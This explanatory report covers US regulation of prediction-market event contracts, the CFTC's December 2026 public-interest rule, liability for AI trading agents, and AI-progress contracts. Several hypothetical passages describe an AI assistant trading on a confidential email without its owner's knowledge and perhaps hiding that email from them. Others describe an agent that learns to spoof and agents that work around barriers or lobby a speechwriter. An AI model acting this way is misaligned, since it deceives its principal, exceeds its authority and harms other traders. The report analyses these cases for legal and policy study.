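A US exchange decides for itself which event contracts to list and then polices their trading. The CFTC mostly steps in afterwards. On 4 December 2026, it approved a final rule on how it will judge contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful acts. Many contracts whose outcome one person can decide, such as a bet on whether a speech will include a certain word, involve none of these. The main protection for those contracts is still the exchange's general duty not to list contracts that are easy to manipulate.

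### How a contract reaches the market

The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, requires a venue that offers event contracts to the general public to register as a designated contract market. These exchanges needed the CFTC's approval before listing a contract until 2000, when Congress introduced self-certification. An exchange can now certify that a contract complies with the Act and open trading on the next business day.

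The exchange is therefore responsible for checking its contracts. As the CFTC explained in its June 2026 proposal, it has limited power to stop a contract once an exchange has certified it. The CFTC can suspend a listing while it pursues the exchange for a false certification, or while it considers a petition to change the contract's terms. It can also bring an enforcement action against the exchange. Each option takes a separate legal effort, and exchanges listed roughly 1,600 contracts in 2025, or more than six every business day.

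The Act also sets core principles that every designated contract market must follow. Core Principle 3 allows it to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Core Principle 2 requires it to enforce their terms, and Core Principle 4 requires it to monitor trading to prevent manipulation, distorted prices and interference with settlement.

### When one person can decide the result

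The Act doesn't specify how easy manipulation has to be before a contract breaks Core Principle 3. One way to judge is to use the earlier inequality, in which changing an event is profitable if qδ > c. An exchange can reduce q, the number of contracts held, by capping positions. It can reduce δ, the manipulator's influence on the result, by writing a different question. Identity checks and penalties raise the cost, c.

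Suppose a contract pays $1 if company A's chief executive says "superintelligence" at a launch event. The executive can raise the chance of a payout from 20% to 100% by saying the word. If the exchange caps positions at 10,000 contracts, a friend who holds the maximum gains $8,000 on average. A cap of 1,000 still leaves $800. No workable cap makes this contract safe, so the exchange has to keep the executive and the executive's friends out of the market, or change the question. It could ask how many of ten companies' chief executives will use the word during the quarter, which would give each of them less influence.

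A contract on company A's release date is somewhat safer, because delaying a launch costs the company money and many people would notice. But an engineer who delays the launch on purpose bears little of that cost.

The CFTC reasoned similarly about sport in June. It considered contracts on a game's result hard to manipulate because many players contribute to the result and no single player can determine it. A player who tried to skew the game would also perform unusually, which surveillance could detect. Neither protection applies to a contract on whether a speaker will say a particular word, since the speaker alone decides and saying it need not look unusual. The Act describes the kind of event these contracts cover as "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract". If a speaker buys Yes and then says the word, the event plainly doesn't fit that description, but the exchange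 may find out only afterwards.

A CFTC staff advisory of 12 March 2026 dealt with contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation, according to the law firm Katten. In September, the agency warned specifically about contracts on what a person will say or do. Such guidance indicates which certifications the agency may question, but the exchange must still decide whether each contract meets Core Principle 3.

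AI agents make that decision harder. An exchange can bar company A's staff from trading the contract on the speech, but an outsider's agent could still email the speechwriter and suggest the word that the contract depends on. The exchange would have to consider both the speaker and anyone who might influence the speaker.

### From a blanket ban to case-by-case review

Some contracts are objectionable even if nobody can manipulate them. In 2010, Congress allowed the CFTC to bar event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest, if they involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is unlawful under federal or state law. The CFTC calls this power the Special Rule and can extend it to similar activities by rule.

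The CFTC implemented the Special Rule in 2011 through Regulation 40.11. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb points out that the regulation covered contracts that merely related or referred to a listed activity. The regulation also left unclear whether the CFTC had to make a finding about a contract before the ban applied, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming*.

The CFTC used the regulation against Kalshi's election contracts in 2023, but Kalshi won in court. The agency dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the change of president (Mayer Brown, 2026). In February 2026 it also withdrew a 2024 proposal to declare every contract involving a listed activity contrary to the public interest.

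The new rules began with a broad request for comment on 16 March 2026. It covered how the core principles apply to prediction markets and how exchanges list contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The proposal published on 12 June dealt only with the Special Rule. The final rule of 4 December has the same title and amends the same regulation, and it doesn't set a new standard for Core Principle 3.

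### How the final rule works

The CFTC's final rule rewrites Regulation 40.11 and adds Appendix F, which explains how the agency will apply the regulation. The agency asks whether a contract involves a listed activity and, if so, whether it is contrary to the public interest. Exchanges can't list a contract if the answer to both questions is yes, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026).

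*The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a contract involves an activity only if something that happens in that activity determines how the contract settles. The CFTC's June version of Appendix F shows which contracts meet this test.

| Contract pays if | Listed activity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government fires a missile at a named city | War | The strike itself decides the result |
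| Brent crude oil closes above $120 | None | A published price decides it, even if war moves that price |
| A foreign leader is out of office by a set date | Assassination | The leader's murder would count |
| The leader leaves by election defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, negotiated departure or natural death | None | The terms exclude murder |
| A pitcher records the most strikeouts in a baseball season | Gaming | Play decides it |
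| A pitcher wins the Cy Young Award | None | A panel of voters decides it |
| A football game draws a certain attendance | None | Ticket buyers decide it |
| A candidate wins an election | None | An election isn't a game |

In the Van Dyke case, prosecutors say a soldier bet that Nicolás Maduro would fall from power. Under the rule, a US exchange that listed such a contract without specifying how Maduro had to leave would face a review over whether it involved assassination. Polymarket's crypto venue isn't a registered exchange, so the rule doesn't bar the same contract there.

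Under the June text, the CFTC weighs several factors in the public-interest part of the test, and no single one decides the result. It considers whether prices could inform economic decisions, whether traders could use the contract to hedge a risk, and whether the exchange is equipped to police the contract and resolve disputes. Unclear settlement terms and special risks of manipulation or leaks count against a contract.

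One factor is who can know the outcome. A contract is more likely to fail if knowledge of the event is concentrated in one person, or if the law bars everyone who has that knowledge from trading. The CFTC's examples are where a military attack will occur and what a referee will decide. Other traders may have no basis for a view, so the public learns little from the price. This reasoning assumes that insiders obey the law and don't trade, unlike the argument that insiders improve prices.

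Another factor favours contracts that people would otherwise trade on less supervised foreign venues, and the CFTC gives it more weight when demand is strong. The argument has some force, since Polymarket's crypto venue already offers an alternative, but it also means that popularity counts in favour of a harmful contract.

The June text said that contracts involving terrorism, assassination or war were highly likely to fail. One reason was that people planning an attack could buy No contracts to make it look unlikely and draw attention away from the target. Contracts on federal crimes would probably fail too, unless they were about general crime rates. Contracts on games of pure chance would also probably fail, because nobody can have useful information about outcomes such as the next spin of a roulette wheel.

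Contracts on the results of professional or college sport are unlikely to fail review if the exchange has suitable surveillance, bars certain traders and works with the sport's governing bodies. Contracts on narrower events are more likely to fail. *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026) quotes a letter from Kalshi's lawyer, William Havemann, on which sports contracts the final rule treats as contrary to the public interest. They include contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, fights, sport below college level and discrete actions by particular participants.

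### What changed between June and December

The final rule keeps much of the June proposal. The passage on sports results that Havemann quotes is almost identical to the proposal's, and Gayed's account of when a contract "involves" an activity also matches it. The proposal described a test with three steps, while reports of the final rule describe two. This difference doesn't indicate that the test changed, because the extra step was a check that the contract was an event contract at all.

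Havemann and Sieroty describe firmer bans than the June text contained. Sieroty writes that the final rule prohibits contracts on games of chance, whereas in June the CFTC said only that it would very probably find against them. The test still requires the CFTC to make that finding. Contracts on sports results aren't guaranteed approval either, because the CFTC expressly declined in the June text to create a safe harbour for them.

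The timing of a review could matter as much as the test the CFTC applies. CoinLab, citing a Cointelegraph report, says that a review must begin within 10 days of a contract's listing and can last up to 90 days. Under the June proposal, the review would count as concluded if the CFTC issued no adverse order, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The exchange would therefore benefit if the CFTC took no action.

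If an exchange listed a contract on 1 March that paid out at the end of the month, the CFTC could open its review as late as 11 March and take until 9 June to decide. Unless trading stopped during the review, the contract would pay out more than two months before that deadline. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* notes more generally that, under the proposal, exchanges could list contracts that the CFTC later finds contrary to the public interest.

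The final rule takes effect 60 days after its publication in the *Federal Register*, so no earlier than February 2027. It won't cover a contract on company A's release date or on what its chief executive says, because neither involves a listed activity. The CFTC couldn't use the Special Rule against such a contract even if only one person knew the answer. It would have to rely on Core Principle 3 or add a new activity to the list.

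### Policing the traders

Exchanges have to monitor every contract they offer, whether or not it involves a listed activity. They also discipline their own members. According to Mayer Brown, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory in February 2026 after a registered exchange closed two cases against members over trading on inside information. Kalshi's lifetime ban on George Santos is another example of an exchange acting as the first enforcer. An exchange's penalty doesn't settle whether a trader is liable for fraud or manipulation.

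Kalshi's rules bar company A's staff from trading the contract on its release, so the exchange needs to know who works there. An identity check confirms a customer's name but not necessarily their employer, and an employee can pass the release date to a friend whose records show no connection with the company.

Sports leagues can help with this problem. In June the CFTC encouraged exchanges to agree to share information with leagues, report suspicious trades to them and consult them about new contracts, and it counts such arrangements in a contract's favour. Product launches have no equivalent body. An exchange could ask company A for a list of everyone who knows the launch date, but the company might reasonably regard that list as a secret too.

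The Act also requires exchanges to set, where needed, either position limits or levels above which a trader has to answer questions. A limit works only if the exchange adds up the positions in all the accounts that one person controls. Otherwise, an owner with 20 AI agents in 20 accounts could hold 20 times the limit. Exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*), which should make linked accounts easier to find.

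The CFTC has its own AI tools for finding suspicious trades, but such tools produce many false alarms when offenders are rare. According to the final rule, as cited by Gayed, 1.55 million customer accounts traded sports contracts in December 2025. Suppose one account in 1,000 is trading on inside information, and a tool flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the others. It would flag about 16,900 accounts, of which only about 1,400, or 8%, would belong to insiders. This would narrow the search considerably, but investigators would still need evidence from outside the trading records.

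An AI trading agent could also be harder to spot than a human insider. An agent that trades thousands of contracts and uses a tip on only one doesn't look like a new account that bets once and stops trading. To catch it, the exchange would have to compare that trade with the agent's usual trading, and might need the agent's logs.

### Objections to the CFTC's approach

Shaw (2026) argues in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that regulators friendly to the industry are misapplying the Act and using procedure to restrict their own powers. The review process gives this criticism some support. Congress said that the CFTC "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest. The June proposal would add milestones, require written findings and close a review if no adverse order followed. Each new requirement would give an exchange another ground to challenge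 a ban.

The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, calls the rule a "durable, transparent framework". Clear criteria help exchanges write safer contracts, as the foreign leader example shows, but they help less with contracts on what a person will say. For those, exchanges still have only the general wording of Core Principle 3 and the CFTC's warnings.

The June proposal also drew fierce opposition from gaming and financial interests, according to Marquez (2026), in *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue*. Sportsbooks have a commercial reason to object, because they need a licence in each state and often pay high state taxes, while exchanges offer similar bets nationwide under federal rules. That commercial interest doesn't refute their complaint that two businesses selling much the same product face different rules.

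Critics also object that ordinary customers lose money to more skilled traders. On 3 December 2026, the CFTC proposed restrictions on advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, sportsbook-style displays of odds and funding by credit card, as Gayed reports. These measures wouldn't make any contract harder to manipulate, and they could widen spreads by driving away noise traders.

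### Whether the federal rules apply at all

The CFTC claims exclusive authority over event contracts on registered exchanges, including sports contracts. Several states say sports contracts are gambling and that exchanges must follow state gambling law. If the states win, an exchange could follow every CFTC rule and still be unable to offer a contract to people in some states.

Federal appeals courts disagree. In 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that the Act gives the CFTC exclusive authority over event contracts. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and California, held that Kalshi's sports contracts are sports wagers and not swaps, the type of derivative on which the CFTC's claim mainly rests. It left election contracts to a lower court. Sieroty reports that in September it also found two Native American tribes likely to succeed in a case over Kalshi's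 sports contracts on tribal land.

Havemann argues that the December rule makes part of the Nevada decision moot. The judges had read the old Regulation 40.11 as a complete ban on contracts involving gaming, and said their reading would apply until the CFTC amended the regulation as proposed. His argument on that point will be strong once the new rule takes effect. But a new public-interest test doesn't address the court's separate conclusion that the contracts aren't swaps.

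The CFTC is trying to settle that question with another pair of proposals, issued in October 2026. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes them as an effort to confirm that sports, politics and culture contracts are outside state authority. According to VitalLaw's *CFTC*, the proposals would classify sports event contracts, but not a sportsbook's bets, as swaps. Courts don't have to accept an agency's reading of a statute, so the proposals may not end the dispute. Kalshi plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear its case.

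Sport made up 58% of Kalshi's volume in November 2026, down from 91% at the start of the year, according to figures from the financial firm Macquarie that Sieroty cites. The contract on company A's release is in a stronger legal position than sports contracts because the Act's definition of a swap includes a contract on an event with a potential "financial, economic, or commercial consequence", and a major AI launch clearly has one.

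## Who answers for an AI agent's trades under US law

A court can't fine or imprison an AI trading agent, so a person or company must bear any penalty for an illegal trade. Deciding who is liable is simple when someone told the agent to break the law, but much harder when nobody did, because the main trading offences require intent or at least recklessness. Skadden's lawyers knew of no AI insider-trading case as of July 2026, so courts have had little chance to settle the question.

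### The state of mind each offence requires

The CFTC adopted two rules in 2011, under powers that Congress had widened the year before. Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud in connection with swaps, futures and commodity sales, including false statements and some uses of inside information. The CFTC has to prove that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, not just carelessly. Recklessness means falling so far below ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing.

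Trading on secret information breaks Rule 180.1 if it breaches a duty of confidence or if the trader got the information by deception. But a farmer whose crop has failed may trade wheat futures before telling anyone, because commodity markets exist partly to let businesses act on what they know about their own affairs.

Rule 180.2 prohibits price manipulation. The CFTC has to show that the defendant was able to influence the price, caused an artificial price and specifically intended to do so. It can prove an attempt by showing only the intent and a step towards carrying it out. In 2018 the CFTC lost a case against the trading firm DRW, whose bids had raised the settlement price of an interest rate contract. The judge accepted that the firm thought the contract was worth more than its price. By the same reasoning, an agent that buys the company A contract at 52 cents because it estimates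 a 60% chance isn't manipulating the price, even if its orders push the quote up.

Spoofing requires that a trader already intend to cancel an order when placing it, and CFTC guidance from 2013 says recklessness isn't enough. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, so investigators look for evidence of a plan. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal spoofing trial. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded but only 0.08% of his large ones, and his programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as a decoy.

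| Offence | State of mind in a civil case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, including misuse of inside information (Rule 180.1) | Intent or recklessness | Trading on a launch date that an employer promised to keep secret |
| Price manipulation (Rule 180.2) | Specific intent to create an artificial price | Buying contracts to lift the quote and so profit from a linked position elsewhere |
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel when placing the order | Posting 5,000 bids to suggest demand, then withdrawing them |

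### A trade that nobody intended

In the earlier example, a publicity agency employee told an AI assistant to maximise profit and gave it access to a work inbox and a trading account. On 27 March the assistant read company A's launch date in a confidential email, bought 3,000 contracts for $920 and made $2,080. Suppose the employee never opened the email and learned of the trade only after the launch.

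If the user had read the email and told the assistant to trade on it, this would be ordinary insider trading. Without that instruction, neither the user nor the software clearly meets every element of the offence. The user, who owed a duty of confidence, didn't know the date. The software used it, but it owes nobody a duty and US law doesn't recognise it as having a state of mind. Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, warned Congress in April 2026 that the agency would find anyone who "engages in fraud, manipulation or insider trading", according to FIA's *CFTC chief defends oversight as Congress presses on insider trading risks* (2026), but it isn't clear that anyone in this example has done so.

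A good log would prove that the trade depended on the email, but not that the user knew about it. The assistant might even have written that it should hide the email from its owner. That note would be useful evidence of what happened, but a court would still have to decide whose intent it showed.

With older trading software, a court can examine what the programmer wanted. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in 2020 in a dispute between the crypto firms Quoine and B2C2, where the programs followed fixed rules. That decision doesn't bind US courts, and the approach is less useful for a language model because nobody wrote a rule telling the assistant to buy after reading that email.

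### The user as the agent's principal

Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a principal (the person an agent acts for) is responsible for what the agent does within the scope of the job, even if the principal doesn't know about it. If a human assistant had read the email and bought the contracts for the user, the CFTC could pursue both of them.

But the Act refers to an "official, agent, or other person", and software isn't a legal person. A court could avoid the problem by treating the AI assistant as a tool, which would make the purchase the user's own act. Federal law on electronic contracts gives this view some support. A contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" made it, if the software's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. A user who handed over a trading account would therefore struggle to get out of a losing trade by blaming the software.

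But a user can be bound by an AI assistant's trade without having committed fraud. If the assistant is only a tool, it has no knowledge or intent that the law could attribute to the user, so the CFTC has to prove the user's own state of mind. If the assistant is an agent in the legal sense, a court would have to decide that software can commit deception for which the user, as principal, is liable.

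The case for holding the user responsible is that otherwise people could reduce their liability by replacing human assistants with software while keeping the profits. The objection is that fraud carries heavy penalties and lasting damage to reputation, and this user may not have meant to deceive anyone.

The publicity agency has a better defence. It answers for what its employees do as part of their jobs, and a purchase in a personal account for personal gain probably falls outside that. If the agency itself ran the assistant to invest the firm's money, it would be in the user's position.

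### Recklessness in setting up the agent

The CFTC's most promising argument against the user is that connecting the inbox to the trading account was reckless. The user's job involved unannounced launches, and nothing stopped the assistant from trading on them. Researchers had also published simulations in which AI models traded on tips, so the danger was publicly known. The user could reply that they hadn't thought about the danger, which sounds more like negligence than recklessness.

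A second trade would be easier to prosecute, because the user would already have seen a $920 purchase three days before a client's launch, found the email that prompted it, and learned what the assistant can do. Leaving the two accounts connected after that would be much harder to excuse. But recklessness would be difficult to prove if the user had kept the accounts separate and the assistant had found a way around the barrier.

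The CFTC must show more than recklessness to prove a violation of Rule 180.2 or the spoofing ban. Suppose an agent learns by trial and error that it can sell at a better price after posting large bids and canceling them. Its owner wanted a profit but never thought about how the agent would make it. The CFTC would have no obvious spoofing case until it could show that the owner knew of the tactic and let it continue.

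Rule 180.1 could fill part of this gap, because false bids deceive other traders and the rule requires only recklessness. The CFTC has brought spoofing cases under it. The CFTC would still need to show that the owner ignored an obvious danger, perhaps by leaving the agent running after the exchange had asked about its cancelled orders.

### What supervisors, brokers and developers owe

Firms registered with the CFTC have a separate duty to supervise how their staff and agents handle customers' accounts. The CFTC can punish a failure to supervise without proving that anyone at the firm intended a violation. If a registered broker had supplied the assistant, the CFTC could ask why the broker let it read a work inbox without first finding out where the customer worked. With that information, the broker could have blocked trades in contracts about the customer's employer and the employer's clients.

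The user has no such duty, because ordinary traders don't have to register. Many also trade without a broker. Breen reports in *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders* that the CFTC sees more retail customers trading directly on event-contract exchanges, whereas futures orders have historically gone through intermediaries. When a customer trades directly, the exchange is the only regulated firm that can notice a suspicious purchase.

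The Act also makes anyone who willfully helps with a violation liable for it. This is hard to prove against a developer. Prosecutors charged the programmer Jitesh Thakkar over software he had built for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who admitted spoofing. The software could keep an order at the back of the queue, where it was unlikely to trade. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

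Thakkar dealt with the trader and built a tool to his specification, whereas a company that supplies a general-purpose language model to millions of people is much further removed from any one trade. The seller of a trading agent would be more exposed to liability if it knew about the problem, and especially if it advertised the agent's ability to find tradable facts in a customer's inbox. Even then, aiding a violation requires that someone else committed one, so the case against the developer could also fail if the user lacked the necessary state of mind.

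### What the rules on automated trading require

The CFTC once planned much stricter controls on automated traders. Regulation Automated Trading, proposed in 2015, would have made some algorithmic trading firms register with the agency and test their software. It would also have let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly because the code contains their strategies. A 2016 revision required a subpoena or a special order from the commissioners to inspect source code, and limited registration to firms trading at least 20,000 contracts a day on average.

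The CFTC abandoned the plan in 2020. Even if adopted, its 20,000-contract threshold would have represented far less money in event contracts than in stock index futures. At 50 cents each, 20,000 event contracts cost $10,000, while the same number of stock index futures represents billions of dollars of shares.

The CFTC adopted its electronic trading risk principles in December 2020 in place of that plan. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, apply risk controls to orders before they are executed, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. These principles could help with an agent that sends thousands of orders by mistake, but they would not stop the publicity agency trade, because an order for 3,000 contracts at the quoted prices would pass a control that checks size and price.

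In December 2024, CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding exchanges, clearing houses and registered firms that their existing obligations apply when they use AI, including systems from outside suppliers. The advisory wasn't a binding rule, and it wasn't addressed to customers who use their own agents.

WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that Selig has indicated the CFTC may regulate AI in higher-risk uses such as trading and financial advice. He expects many new tools that let people develop strategies and get advice through a chat window.

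### When selling an agent makes a firm an adviser

Some of those tools may already fall under the rules for commodity trading advisors. A commodity trading advisor is a person or firm that, for compensation or profit, advises others on trading futures or swaps, including through electronic media. Advisors must register with the CFTC unless an exemption applies.

Software can count as advice. A company sold a program called Recurrence, which told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and urged them to follow its signals mechanically. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the company had to register, even though customers placed the trades themselves.

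Two exemptions matter most for sellers of AI agents. One covers an advisor with no more than 15 clients in the past year who doesn't offer advisory services to the public. The other covers an advisor who neither directs clients' accounts nor tailors advice to individual clients, such as the publisher of a newsletter. The CFTC adopted this second exemption in the same year as the Recurrence decision, so a seller of uniform signals might now qualify.

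A chatbot that considers a customer's savings and recommends a contract would probably not qualify, because the advice is tailored. A service that places trades for customers without asking them each time would probably not qualify either, because it directs their accounts. The answer is less clear for a company that sells software which customers install, configure and run themselves, since it could argue that the customer directs the account. A developer who gives the software away and earns nothing from it has a stronger case for not being an advisor at all.

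Registration would let the CFTC inspect a firm and enforce its duty to supervise, but it wouldn't make the firm automatically responsible for every illegal trade by its customers' agents. Whether the rules apply also depends partly on whether sports event contracts are swaps, which is disputed. If they aren't, advice on them may not make a seller a commodity trading advisor.

### What the November 2026 reporting rule will show

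On 23 November 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on the data that exchanges must report about event contracts. According to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the rule creates an alternative reporting framework for certain contracts that traders fully fund in advance. Exchanges had relied on temporary letters from CFTC staff that let them report such contracts like futures instead of swaps. Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets* counts 16 such letters since 2017.

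The bigger change for traders is that exchanges must find out more about them. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, lists the details that they must send the CFTC in daily files:

- the trader's name, physical address, email address and phone number
- the trader's occupation and employer
- anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least a 10% financial interest.

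Breen explains that exchanges previously had to supply identifying data only if they kept it. The CFTC said in its proposal that it needed the data to detect insider trading and prevent wash trading. It also wants to follow traders across exchanges that list similar contracts.

The requirements start at different times. Tupikova gives 29 January 2027 as the start of the new regime, and Gayed reports that the first requirements apply 60 days after the rule's publication. These include public data on each trade and a report, by noon on the next business day, of how each contract settled and which source determined the result. Reporting of large positions starts on 26 July 2027. Gayed reports that the identity files are due 12 months after publication, which would be the end of November 2027 if the January date marks the end of the 60-day period.

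None of the listed identity details would show that an AI runs an account. A person would give the same name, address and employer whether they traded by hand or left everything to an agent. The public trade data won't show this either, since it covers only the time, contract, quantity and price.

The files could still help identify the person responsible. In the example, they would show that the buyer worked for a publicity agency, and an investigator could then ask whether company A was a client. They could also connect 20 agents in accounts under different company names if one person held at least 10% of each. They would be less useful for finding a friend who trades on the employee's behalf.

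Large-position reporting will miss most small agents. The CFTC proposed a threshold of 125,000 contracts, according to Seward & Kissel, and a Yes position of that size at 52 cents costs $65,000. The six agents in Prediction Arena had $10,000 each. The identity files also cover smaller traders, so they are more likely to help in a case like the publicity agency's.

Exchanges that list event contracts could ask customers to label automated orders, which would be better than guessing from the number of trades. CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, already requires a label that distinguishes manual from automated orders. To distinguish AI agents from fixed-rule bots, exchanges would have to add a separate category and trust owners to choose it honestly.

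### The CFTC's forum on agentic finance

The CFTC chose artificial intelligence and "agentic finance" (financial transactions by autonomous software) as the subject of its first Frontier Forum, on 28 October 2026. In the announcement (CFTC, 2026), Selig said that the agency "must engage directly with the people building, using, and studying" new market technologies.

EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) describes an agenda with two sessions. One covered how advanced AI might change trading, risk management and oversight. The other covered agents that carry out transactions for market participants, including which CFTC requirements might apply to them. The agenda included no regulatory decisions.

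Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig also promised to be mindful of the risks and asked the industry for ideas. His remarks leave room for both new rules and guidance on existing ones. They don't settle whether the user in the publicity agency example broke the law.

### Existing law, registration or strict liability

The argument for relying on existing law is that it already covers the worst conduct. Someone who uses an agent to commit fraud is as guilty as someone who places the orders by hand, and the recklessness standard covers owners who ignore obvious dangers. The CFTC can also act now, without first defining an AI agent in a rule that new technology might soon make outdated. The weakness is that an agent could manipulate prices or spoof without anyone having the specific intent those offences require.

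Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), propose dealing with such gaps through objective standards. A court would compare the software's conduct with what the law expects of a reasonable person, and hold the people who built or used it responsible. In the example, the court could ask whether a reasonable human assistant would have bought the contracts after reading the email, without having to find out what the AI intended. But Congress or the courts would have to change offences that now depend on a guilty state of mind.

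Yavar Bathaee, in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), suggests a sliding scale in which courts would require less proof of intent the less people supervise an AI system or understand its decisions. This would encourage owners to supervise their systems and keep good logs. It would also make cases harder to predict, since courts would have to judge how much supervision was enough.

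Registration would connect each agent to a named owner before anything went wrong. The CFTC would know whom to call to switch an agent off, and would have a more accurate count of AI traders than current estimates provide. But people who plan to break the rules are the least likely to register, and a full licensing process would be excessive for someone using a chatbot to trade $200. A marker on agents' orders would provide some of the same information with much less effort. Either approach would help investigators find the owner without settling whether the owner was liable.

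Under strict liability, an AI agent's owner would pay for any harm the agent caused, whether or not anyone was at fault. David Vladeck argued for this in *Machines without Principals* (2014), mainly with driverless cars in mind. Strict liability would give owners a reason to take precautions that courts might never think to require. Suppose a separate trading account costs $100 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $20,000 harm from 2% to 0.2%. An owner liable for that harm would save an average of $360 a year in damages, which is more than the account costs.

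The incentive is much weaker if most illegal trades go unnoticed. With a 10% chance of detection, the same precaution saves the owner only $36 a year. The owner would have to pay about three times the harm for the precaution to be worth $100. Bathaee also objects that strict liability favours large companies, which can absorb or insure against losses that would ruin a small developer.

A milder version would take away the profit without proof of fault and reserve fines for owners who acted recklessly or intentionally. The publicity agency employee would have to give up the $2,080 but wouldn't be labeled a fraudster over an email they never read. Taking away the profit would be a poor deterrent on its own, because an owner who risks losing only that profit has little reason to disconnect the inbox.

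## Contracts on AI progress and what their prices can tell

An AI-progress contract is an event contract on a model release, a benchmark score, a leaderboard rank or another AI milestone. An AI model can both trade these contracts and be the subject of them, and the company that built it often knows the outcome first. There appears to be no published calibration figure for these contracts alone. The nearest evidence comes from surveys and forecasting sites, where most people have underestimated how fast AI would advance. Mowshowitz showed in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the forecasting site Metaculus projected a proof of the hypothesis for about 2035 just before Anthropic announced one in November 2026.

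### What traders can bet on

Kalshi and Polymarket both list monthly contracts on which AI model will rank first on Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model. Traders pick a model on Kalshi and a company on Polymarket. The monthly figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million of volume on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi between August 2025 and October 2026. Polymarket's volume peaked at $36.3 million for December 2025. It was only $4.2 million for October 2026, even though prediction markets as a whole set a record that month.

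Kalshi and Polymarket use the same leaderboard but can pay out differently. Kalshi doesn't list every model that could win. In July, September and October 2026, every model it listed lost, while Polymarket paid out on Anthropic twice and on Google once. The venues will also check the December ranking two hours apart, so a change of leader in between would affect only Polymarket.

Kalshi and Polymarket also break ties differently. Kalshi's contract terms, *TOPMODEL*, use a ranking that treats models as tied unless the gap between them is statistically clear. Ties go to the model with the higher score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Polymarket's last tiebreaker is the alphabetical order of the companies.

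Other contracts on AI progress can be very thinly traded. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists five contracts with a total volume of $95,000, $38 of it from the previous day. Kalshi also has contracts on when someone will settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Another pays if OpenAI announces by a given date that it has attained artificial general intelligence (AGI). Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows spring 2026 prices of 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

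| Contract | Settlement source | Who may know early | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked model at month's end | Arena's leaderboard | Arena's staff, and developers testing unreleased models | Voters, Arena and developers |
| Release by a date | The company's launch | Employees, testers and publicity agencies | Whoever sets the launch date |
| Benchmark score by a date | The benchmark's maintainer or the developer | Developers and evaluators | The developer, and the model taking the test |
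| Mathematical proof by a date | Experts, a journal or a prize committee | Researchers and internal AI agents | Whoever decides when to publish |
| AGI by a date | The company's announcement | The company's leaders | The same leaders |

In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues let AI agents trade 29 series of contracts, including Kalshi's top-model series. One agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro, the winning model in Kalshi's January 2026 contract, so that agent could bet on its own model. However, most of the agents' settled positions were in weather contracts, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well AI models trade contracts on AI progress.

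### Who learns first

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had a computer-checked version of the proof the next day and published both on 26 October, alongside its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). For eight days, its researchers, and any AI agents with access to their files, could have traded on a nearly certain result that outsiders didn't know about.

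For the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, the gap between result and announcement was four days. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with the company's Claude model. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge dates the main result to 16 November. Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Alpöge announced it on 20 November and had used an unreleased model.

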